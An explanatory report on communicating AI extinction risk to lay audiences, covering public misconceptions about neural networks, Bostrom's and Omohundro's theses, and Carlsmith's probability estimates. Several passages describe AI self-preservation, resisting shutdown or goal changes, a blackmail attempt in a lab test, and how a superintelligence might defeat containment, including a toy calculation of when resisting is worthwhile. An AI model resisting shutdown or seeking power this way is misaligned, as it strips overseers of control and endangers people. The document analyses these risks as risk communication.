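# Explaining AI extinction risk to non-technical audiences: plain and philosophical ways of making the case

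## The claim, and what "plain" and "philosophical" mean

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. Some researchers who build AI systems, and some philosophers and campaigners, think the chance is high enough to demand action now. They have struggled to explain why to people without a technical background, and they disagree about how to explain it better.

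The claim is that AI could cause human extinction. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The companies cannot write goals into such a system the way a programmer writes instructions, so it may pursue something they did not intend. If it is also much more capable than the people in charge of it, they may be unable to correct, stop or direct it, which is what "loss of control" means here. The system might then drive humanity extinct by killing people to stop them interfering, or by using up what they need to live.

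Informed people dispute every step, including whether the companies can succeed and how soon, whether such a system would have goals in any strong sense, whether the methods for shaping its behaviour will hold, and whether a clever program could escape the control of people who can switch it off. Some who expect a loss of control think humanity would survive but lose its power permanently, and surveys often combine that outcome with extinction in a single question. Defenders of the claim are also uncertain about parts of it. In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026), Linchuan Zhang argues for the whole claim but leaves open whether superhuman AI is three or thirty years away, and grants that the companies' patchwork of safety measures might work. A sceptical blog post from Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), rejects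 the inference that a system with a goal would be willing to remove anything in its way.

### The same claim twice

Here is the claim as somebody might put it to a neighbour:

> A few big companies are trying to build machines smarter than any person. They grow these machines rather than write them line by line, and nobody can check what the machines will end up aiming for. If they aim for something we didn't intend, and they're better than us at getting it, we may not be able to stop them, and everyone could die.

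And here it is in the vocabulary of the people who developed it:

> The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Current training methods don't ensure that it would have the goal its developers intended. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist changes to its goals. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore tend to disempower humanity, and human extinction would be a likely by-product.

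The everyday passage doesn't explain why a machine with a slightly wrong goal would kill anybody. The technical passage does, through instrumental convergence, but it mentions no company, product or event, so the listener has nothing to look up or check. Much of the disagreement over how to explain AI risk is about which omission does more damage.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than rules a person wrote. Training adjusts those numbers automatically until the program's outputs score well on a chosen measure. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

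The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two theses their standard wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than wisdom and doesn't include decency. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step toward something else. (This definition comes from *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, which supplied its own after finding none in Bostrom's later book.) The words "in principle" limit the thesis to which minds are possible, so it gives no estimate of which ones companies will build.

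Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means are useful for many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources.

In this report, the "philosophical" version of the case for AI risk rests on general principles about intelligence, goals and agents, often with thought experiments. The "plain" version consists of a few everyday sentences about companies, machines and what the machines have done.

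### Three choices that the debate runs together

People who argue over the plain and philosophical versions are usually arguing about several things at once, including whether to use everyday or technical words and whether to say "extinction" outright or hold it back. They may also disagree about whether to reason from past events or from general principles. A speaker can decide each of these separately.

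Vocabulary is the easiest to see, though people often mistake shortness for plainness. In April 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about AI for more than two decades, published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The post's core argument fits into a tweet of about forty words, among them "STEM AI", "decisive advantage" and "instrumental subgoals". The post says that if someone picked at random a plan that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, pressing a button to carry it out "would kill all humans, with very high probability". Its example of such a goal is "fast-running whole-brain emulation", a working copy of a human brain in software. This is a blunt way to say that everyone dies, but a stranger to the field would be lost by the second clause.

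The reverse also happens. *Deadly by Default*, an 8,000-word primer by a MIRI employee, aims to make the case in language that "a smart high-schooler could follow". Its author knew of no short, simple document that already did so.

Insiders seem to find it hard to write plainly even when they want to. Zhang read earlier introductions before writing his own. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), he complains that they rely on insider jargon, sound like science fiction and keep stopping to explain how they differ from other people's arguments. He adds that many of them spend their time on insider debates and seem to be shadow-boxing. He admits that his own article still does some of this, including using jargon.

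Leaving out extinction is different from avoiding jargon. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really feared. They went no further than saying that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his or her own worries were much bigger: recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better AI systems) and superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", starting in perhaps three years. The guests had used everyday words and a concrete example but left out extinction, which the official then raised in jargon.

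Soares takes such episodes as evidence that people will listen to the blunt version. He means blunt content, not a blunt tone, since arrogance can put people off whatever the message. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of private anecdotes and endorsements for a book he was about to publish. He concedes that it is filtered "in some ways". He had also advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, to be far more explicit about extinction. They weren't, and the governor vetoed the bill. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that it was already slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had never understood it to be about extinction. He accepts that the episode fits both readings.

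Speakers who hold back from discussing extinction often turn to nearer harms, which people already feel or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children and the local effects of data centres. Arguments about these harms are not necessarily easier to follow. "Labour-substituting automation erodes the bargaining position of incumbent workers" describes something a listener may be deeply worried about, but it is as dry and abstract as Bostrom's writing.

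The remaining choice is between cases and principles, and either can be put in everyday words. "In a laboratory test, an AI system tried to blackmail the developer who was going to replace it" is a plainly worded case. "The model exhibited self-preserving misalignment in an agentic evaluation" could describe the same case, but few people outside the field would recognise it. "Whatever you want to get done, you can't do it if somebody switches you off" is a general principle, one half of instrumental convergence, and a child can follow it. An early text from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) also makes a general argument without naming any thesis. It sets aside the "robot rebellion" of fiction and locates the danger in the fact that "human survival requires scarce resources", for which AIs may have other uses.

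Writers can easily make several of these choices at once without noticing. *KISS AI Safety*, a forum post named after the engineers' rule "Keep It Simple, Stupid", objects to terms like "instrumental convergence", "Omohundro drives" and "mesa-optimization" (roughly, training that produces a system with a goal of its own). But the four-sentence pitch it offers instead also replaces the general argument about goals with examples of how machines have already behaved, and includes the blunt statement that we may all die. A reader could agree that the jargon should go and still want the general argument included.

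Researchers can partly measure which choices work. In a message test, they show people different messages and record which ones change beliefs, preferences or actions. Salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, should be kept separate from the other outcomes. Somebody may agree that AI could kill everyone and still rank it well below the price of food.

### Why the case began in philosophical form

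The fear predates the computer. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler, worried that machines would become the dominant power on Earth, called for "war to the death" against them. By 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to surpass human abilities and eventually take control. The modern argument owes most to the statistician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War.

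Good (1966) reasoned from a definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

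Good meant this as hopeful. His opening sentence said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found that Good had changed his mind by 1998. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over. He based this revision on how nations behave and needed no new fact about machines to make it.

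That absence largely explains the style. Someone who wants to warn about a technology that doesn't exist yet can't describe how it behaves, so they have to argue in general terms that cover everything it might be. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that certain tendencies, including self-protection and gathering resources, would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom said in 2012 that instrumental reasoning might predict some of what a superintelligence would do "even if we know virtually nothing about that superintelligence's final goals".

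They also wrote abstractly to stop readers from picturing a person inside the machine. Bostrom opens his paper with people who say their car "didn't want to start". He then borrows a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, about old science-fiction covers on which aliens carry off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed that a creature with a different evolutionary history would share human tastes. Bostrom also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Some of the stiff language that now puts listeners off was therefore meant to prevent a misunderstanding, and anyone who removes it has to prevent that misunderstanding in another way.

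The early writers could be vivid when they chose. Good, in a 1970 text that Muehlhauser quotes, explained why "switch off the power" might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who wouldn't mind losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Anybody can follow this thought experiment, but a sceptic in 1970 could dismiss it as a story.

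The audience mattered as well. Muehlhauser traces many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published to Extropians, a mailing list launched in 1991, where a small group of enthusiasts argued for years. Yudkowsky went on to write for LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the case to general readers, but the concepts had developed among people who enjoyed this kind of argument and already thought the topic respectable. Zhang writes that sounding like science fiction may have been right historically, but that introductions "in the year 2026" don't need to.

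Eleni Angelou's *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* is an early account of how outsiders responded to the case for AI risk. She posted it in September 2022, about three months before the release of ChatGPT, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She reported that people outside the movement tended to think the warning was about either another Industrial Revolution that would take their jobs or robots setting cities on fire. Academics could be just as hard to reach. Some dismissed Bostrom's paperclip argument, about a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, as science fiction because they found it too weird to be good analytic philosophy.

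Angelou also described a rough consensus within the movement that speaking bluntly in public would cause "social havoc". On this view, even an accurate understanding of the risk might crash the stock market or lead people to break laws because nothing mattered any more. She was writing from her own experience and cited no survey, and Bostrom's book had by then been on sale for eight years without causing riots. Still, she reported that some people kept quiet about extinction because they feared the public would believe them, which is different from fearing ridicule.

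She closes with eight reasons why the subject is so hard to discuss, none of them about vocabulary. A couple reflect the time when she wrote, such as the newness of the research groups and the shortage of peer-reviewed papers. Others seem likely to last: the topic is strange, the uncertainty is uncomfortable, and people in most eras have believed that theirs was the decisive one, which is a reason to doubt that ours is.

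## What listeners need to know about neural networks

Most people's idea of a computer program comes from ordinary software, and it is accurate for that kind of software. A programmer writes rules, such as "passengers over 65 pay half fare", and the computer follows them. If the program charges a 70-year-old full fare, someone can find the faulty line of code and correct it. Any harm the program does comes from a person who wrote a bad rule or gave a bad order.

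Someone who thinks of AI in this way will object to the argument for extinction risk at nearly every step. If the speaker says that an AI system might do something its makers never intended, the listener answers that it only does what they programmed it to do and, if the speaker insists, that they should program it not to. If the speaker warns that people could lose control of the system, the listener suggests switching it off. If the speaker explains that the system might want to stay on, the listener asks who told it to want that.

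All four replies make sense if a person wrote the program's rules. A programmer could then add a prohibition as another rule, and the program would resist being switched off, or want anything at all, only if someone had written that in. A speaker can answer each reply separately without addressing the assumption they share.

People who know the subject say similar things. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists (EAs) who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought their movement overrated the problem. One said that AIs "must exist within a framework that we design" and cannot think outside that box. Asked whether an AI could get rich on the stock market, another answered that this would take years and that "someone would notice and switch the AGI off". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that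 can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A third thought that AI had no motive to grow, since nothing gave it a reason to exist. The group had plainly met the arguments before, since about 90% had spent at least ten hours on AI safety and a quarter worked with AI professionally. Trötzmüller went looking for sceptics, so his interviews don't show how common each objection is.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports another set of interviews, conducted with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One participant, called Paul in the paper, had sat on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. He said that AI "can't be an agent of evil when it's just doing as it was told", and that the blame belongs to whoever gave the order. Paul was talking about responsibility, and someone who understands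 how AI works can still hold that humans are always to blame. But he assumes that someone gave an order, and in a loss of control there might not be one.

### How the public thinks chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reworked their published data. About 45% of respondents thought the chatbot was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human was writing the replies. Only 28% picked the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Random guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

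On a separate question about how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents knew that the systems learn from huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

Only a third of respondents held the strict version of the programmed-machine picture, and more of them imagined a store of answers. The two mistakes cause a speaker much the same trouble, because both imply that a person supplied whatever comes out, and stored answers are if anything less frightening than programmed rules. Both mistakes are understandable. Older people were more likely to choose the programmers' rules, and Anthis and colleagues note that for long stretches since the 1940s, researchers did build AI mainly by coding rules into it. The look-up answer also has some truth in it. In *Six misconceptions about large language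 models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) explains that many products fetch documents and add them to the text that the model works from. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of neural network behind a chatbot.) The model still composes its reply word by word, but someone who has watched a chatbot search the web might reasonably choose "database".

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief about the database. In the Searchlight data, 44% of regular users held it, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Meanwhile, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI chatbots by February 2026, up from 72% in 2024.

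*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers-led survey of 5,154 US adults from July 2026. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 48%, about the same as guessing. Among daily users, 82% claimed to understand the basics, and their average score was 49%. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between daily users' confidence and their scores.

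Most listeners also don't know the terms insiders use. If a speaker begins with "LLMs aren't programmed in the usual sense", most of the audience won't understand the first word. In April 2026 YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could correctly identify "LLM". Among Baby Boomers, the generation that supplies many lawmakers, it was 18%.

### Training with one number

The correction is easiest to see in the smallest possible case. Suppose we want a program that turns one number into another, and we have a single example to teach it with: when 2 goes in, 6 should come out. The program, or model, is

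y = w × x

where x is the number going in, y is the prediction, and w is a number that training may change. At the start w is 0, so the model predicts 0, which is wrong. We measure how wrong with the formula (6 − 2w)², the square of the gap between the right answer and the prediction. At the start that gives an error of 36.

Training now repeats one small calculation. It works out how steeply the error rises or falls as w changes, then moves w a little in the direction that reduces the error. The slope here is −4 × (6 − 2w). The size of each move is the slope multiplied by a step size, in this case 0.05, so each step adds 0.2 × (6 − 2w) to w. The first step starts at w = 0 and adds 0.2 × 6, which makes w 1.2. The next step repeats the calculation with w at 1.2.

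| Step | w | Prediction when x = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 2.352 | 4.704 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 2.982 | 5.964 | 0.001 |

Each step closes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, and after a few more steps the model triples any number it is given. Nobody wrote the 3 into the code, which contains the multiplication, the error formula and the step size of 0.05, but no instruction to triple anything.

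People still chose everything else, including the example, the error formula and the shape of the model, and a careless choice would have ruined the training. With a step size of 0.3, for example, w jumps to 7.2, then to −2.88, and the swings keep growing. Trötzmüller's interviewee was therefore right that AI systems exist within a framework that we design. But we don't write the model's behaviour directly. If we want it to quadruple numbers instead, there is no line of code for tripling that we can edit. We have to give it a new example, 2 and 8, and train it again.

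### From one number to billions

The toy example is misleading in one respect. Anyone who sees w = 3 knows exactly what the model will do, but that stops being true almost as soon as models grow.

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Lin describes its training as reducing an error measure called cross-entropy over a very large body of text. For a single token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it 1%, the error is about 4.6, and if it gave it 50%, about 0.7. Otherwise, training follows the procedure above of measuring the error, nudging the numbers and repeating.

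Large models just have far more numbers to adjust. Companies mostly don't disclose the size of their leading models, but Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion numbers. Someone who read one every second, without sleeping, would need a little over 2,200 years to finish.

Someone who read through all of a neural network's numbers wouldn't learn much about how it works. A toy model with two adjustable numbers, y = w₁ × w₂ × x, can learn to triple its input by settling on 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, or −1 and −3. A reader who found the 1.5 would have no reason to think of tripling, because the number has no meaning by itself. In a large network, the effect of each number depends on an enormous number of others and on the text that goes in.

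A further problem, which matters more to the argument about AI risk, is that many rules can fit the same training examples. The example "2 becomes 6" fits "multiply by 3", but it also fits "add 4" and "square it and add 2". Given a 10, those rules produce 30, 14 and 102. The toy model could only learn to multiply, because we allowed it nothing else. A large network can represent a vast range of rules, and its makers can't tell from a good score on the training examples which one it has learned. They test it on new examples, but they can't test every situation it will encounter.

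A listener may ask why companies don't just program an AI not to behave badly. Companies do try to prevent bad behavior, largely by training their models further. They show the model good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and train it toward the ones the raters prefer. One of the six misconceptions Lin lists is that this training adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core. The training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can point to the place where the prohibition is. But the listener is partly right, because the product around the model may include filters that check what goes in and out, and programmers can edit the code that runs those filters. A speaker who claims that nobody can write rules for a chatbot is therefore wrong, and some listeners may know that.

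Listeners who learn that a chatbot predicts the next word may also dismiss it as "just autocomplete" and nothing to fear. Lin counts this as a misconception too, because it confuses how a company trains a model with what the finished system can do. A program can treat the model's output as an action, such as a database query, carry it out, and feed the result back to the model in its next prompt. The model is still predicting the next word at each step, but the whole loop can work as a "decision-making controller". Lin objects just as firmly to calling these systems "protominds" and warns that fluent writing is no evidence of beliefs or desires, so a speaker who has corrected the idea that AI is a programmed machine gains little by suggesting that it is a small person instead.

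### Is it true that "nobody understands how these machines work"?

Speakers usually use this sentence instead of the explanation above. It is short, needs no arithmetic, and gets people's attention. Whether it is true depends on what "understand" means.

The people who build neural networks understand a good deal about them. They know the arithmetic in every step and the rule that adjusts the numbers, and they have published most of the general principles. A listener who repeats "nobody understands them" to an engineer may hear a detailed explanation of the design and decide that the speaker's other claims were exaggerated too.

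Researchers can also read some of what happens inside a network, and the field of interpretability tries to work out how a network arrives at its output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool built around two of the field's methods. Both are applied to layers, the stages through which a model processes text. The first method, the logit lens, converts the model's internal state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it had to answer at that point. The second is activation patching. A researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and records its internal state at one layer and one word. The researcher then gives it "The Colosseum is in", which normally leads to "Rome", but swaps in the recorded state at the same layer. If the model now answers "Paris", that piece of its internal state was enough to change the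 city.

This is real knowledge about cause and effect inside a network, but it is narrow. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may not be what the model uses, and later layers can overwrite it. A single patch tests only one state and one pair of sentences, so serious studies repeat the experiment across layers, positions and many prompts. The team saw how hard it is to generalise when they taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students. One student asked a model to continue a list that ran from "man: woman" through "actor: actress" to "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This hints at a stereotype, but the student was still "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions from it about the model in general.

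Other methods go further. Lincroft and colleagues credit tools including those that trace a model's internal circuits with "substantial progress" on what language models represent and how they compute. So the flat claim that "nobody understands how these machines work" is false. But finding where a model handles the location of the Eiffel Tower is far from knowing what it would do with access to a company's servers and an instruction it could satisfy in several ways. Researchers can't learn that from the logit lens or activation patching. A less striking sentence would be more accurate and would hold up in the conversation with the engineer: "The people who build these systems can't look inside and tell you everything they'll do."

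Even the accurate version proves less than speakers sometimes hope, because people often rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and no single person understands the whole of an airliner. Simon, a salesman interviewed by Anthis and colleagues, said something similar about AI: people build "bits on bits on bits on bits", and nobody fully understands the whole process. But somebody designed each part of an airliner and can say what it is for. Aspirin is reassuring only because we know from long use what it does, and because a tablet can't act on its own. Not understanding a system becomes a reason for alarm when the system is very capable and can act in the world, and a speaker has to argue for each of those conditions separately.

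### How much of this a listener needs

Teaching people how language models work is slow. Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 adults who had no background in AI but were at least moderately interested in it. In a session of about an hour, each used either PatchLens or an established teaching tool called Transformer Explainer, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group got 57% right and the other group 67%, a difference too uncertain to show which tool teaches better. There was no test beforehand, so we don't know how much they learned. But even with their interest and a tool made for teaching, both groups missed a third or more of the questions. One of the PatchLens group's weakest areas was the difference between producing an answer and retrieving one, which is the database mistake again. The team also describes an earlier experiment in which interactive tutorials improved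 people's understanding of three other subjects, including fairness and diversity, but scores on language models fell in every group.

To follow the argument for AI extinction risk, listeners mainly need to know that a neural network's behaviour comes from training and that no person wrote it. They don't need technical details such as what a token is. This fact answers the objection that an AI system only does what somebody programmed it to do, and it shows why "program it not to" is harder than it sounds. It also partly answers "who told it to want that?", because training can leave a model with tendencies that nobody chose, though whether such tendencies count as wants is disputed. It doesn't answer "switch it off", since a trained system needs power like any other. Explaining why switching it off might not be enough requires a separate argument.

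More knowledge doesn't reliably make people more worried, either. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees accurately described AI systems as "fancy nonlinear functions of training data", and gave this as a reason to doubt that they would ever do almost anything a person can. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI, and the experts saw less risk and more benefit. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier, while in others, people with more technical competence or education trusted it more. All of these studies compare different groups of people, so they don't show how one person's views change after learning something new, and few of the 71 developments that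 Brauner's team used are anything like extinction. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone who rejects the argument has misunderstood the technology. Neither the polls nor the PatchLens study tested whether learning the single fact about training changes anyone's mind about the danger.

People who explain AI risk often leave out this explanation, even though one sentence may be enough. The likely reason is the curse of knowledge, which the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described in 1989. In their experiments, people with extra information had to predict the judgments of people without it, and they could not set aside what they knew, even when doing so was in their interest. Trading in a market cut the effect by about half.

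Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). He suggests that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people with no writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is or why water is worth drinking. Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener accepts and what the speaker wants to show. On his account, we expect this distance to be short, so speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the 1989 experiments support the practical point without it.

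AI researchers usually leave out the step about training, which they learned so long ago that it seems too obvious to mention. They begin with what might go wrong when a system learns the wrong goal, while the listener still assumes that someone typed the goal in. Sometimes they even reinforce that assumption out of politeness. Deepak, a data scientist interviewed by Anthis and colleagues, lets his family think that he does something like software engineering, because several of his uncles work in software and also spend all day on their laptops.

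## The philosophical version of the argument

The philosophical version tries to explain how an AI system whose behaviour nobody wrote could be deadly without bearing anyone ill will. The argument needs this step because an unplanned machine might simply be useless. Omohundro and Bostrom supplied the two general principles behind the argument. Joseph Carlsmith then laid it out as numbered premises, each with a probability, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes.

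### Wouldn't a superintelligence know better?

People who ask this expect intelligence to bring wisdom, but the orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, in Bostrom's narrow sense, can serve any goal. One of his imaginary systems has the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If its makers improve its planning, it gets better at counting sand, but better planning would never lead it to conclude that the count is pointless.

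A listener may object that a very intelligent machine would discover what is right and then care about it. Bostrom replies that if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, the machine could learn every moral truth and go on counting. If Hume was wrong, the machine might still have a desire strong enough to override what it had learned, or it might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

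Anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition of intelligence will find little to dispute in the thesis, apart from a few exceptions that he himself allows, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. But not much follows from the thesis, because it is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. Carlsmith, crediting David Chalmers, adds that high intelligence and certain goals could still tend strongly to go together. So the thesis refutes the claim that a machine will be good because it is intelligent, but not the claim that it will be good because its makers will train it well.

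### Why would it want to hurt us?

Omohundro opens his paper by arguing that an AI system with harmless goals may still be harmful, and instrumental convergence is the reason. A system whose goal is to count grains of sand can't count if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If somebody changes its goal to counting seashells, it will count less sand, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would let it count faster and recheck its total. These aims could bring it into conflict with people, who control the off switch and use the same energy. Bostrom gives the example of a system that calculates the digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and turn on them if it expected to produce more by destroying them.

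In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro considered the simple remedy of giving a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own code. He expected the system to treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden computations. This is a vivid answer to "just forbid it", but it is hard to reconcile with his other claim that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification. If the revulsion were really part of the system's goals, the system would have a reason to keep it.

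The argument does establish that many goals supply a reason to resist being switched off. Whether the system acts on that reason depends on the circumstances, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a system cares only about finishing a task. It expects a 90% chance of finishing if it stays on, and 10% if it is off, since somebody else may do the job. It could resist being switched off, with a probability q of getting away with it, but if it fails, people will undo its work and the task will never get done. Then

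chance of finishing if it complies = 0.1

chance of finishing if it resists = 0.9 × q

Resisting is better only when q is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. A weak system with no hope of winning would comply, while a more capable system with the same goal would resist. This is why people who make the argument don't find the good behaviour of today's systems very reassuring. Carlsmith also argues that systems already in use might behave well for a long time because an open bid for power isn't yet worth the risk of detection.

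The example also shows that the argument assumes the system doesn't value complying enough for its own sake. If the system values compliance at 0.8 or more, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1, no value of q makes resistance worthwhile. Instrumental convergence is therefore dangerous only if developers fail to instil something like this value.

Bostrom's claims are milder than the versions that circulate. He writes of many agents, not all, and discusses exceptions at length. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it as a partner, and one with a reliable adviser might not need to become more intelligent itself. His argument for gathering resources without limit applies to a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent that can't expand easily, or that has equally strong competitors, may find expansion not worth the effort. A speaker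 therefore can't cite Bostrom for the claim that any AI would try to take over the world.

### Giving it a better goal, or stopping it

The obvious reply to the sand counter example is to give the AI a better goal. Bostrom agrees that someone might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that values only the digits of pi. This was a guess when he made it in 2012, and the principles don't show whether it is true.

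Carlsmith's reason, which is closer to how companies work, is that a system that scores well in training may still be pursuing something its developers didn't intend. MIRI's essay on the basic reasons to expect ruin adds that developers can't train a system not to kill people by letting it kill some and correcting it, so they have to use imperfect substitutes.

None of this proves that developers will fail. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a powerful system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and he thinks this might not be "that hard". Training strongly against visible power-seeking, for example, might help a lot. Disagreement among informed people is most reasonable at this step, which depends on engineering that philosophical argument can't settle in advance.

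The last question is why people couldn't just stop the system. Carlsmith contrasts it with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A capable agent with a conflicting objective would work against the people trying to contain it. MIRI's essay lists several advantages such a system could have, including speed, mathematical ability and the ability to add hardware, and suggests that any one of them might be enough to put it far ahead of human scientists. These considerations make it plausible that people would lose, but they leave open how large an advantage the machine would need and how quickly it could turn better reasoning into power over the physical world.

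### Six premises, about 5%

Carlsmith asks whether all this will happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true. The wording below is simplified, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what having power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
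| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

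An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Permanent human disempowerment can qualify even if everyone survives, so a speaker who quotes this 5% estimate as the chance of extinction misquotes it.

The figure is also less exact than it looks in the table. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises. When he put in low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%.

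Setting the argument out like this lets people see exactly where they disagree, but it also gives them six points at which to reject it. Someone who finds premise 5 hard to believe may feel entitled to drop the subject. Yet if they halve Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, the total is still about 2.6%. To get close to zero, they have to be nearly certain that some premise is false.

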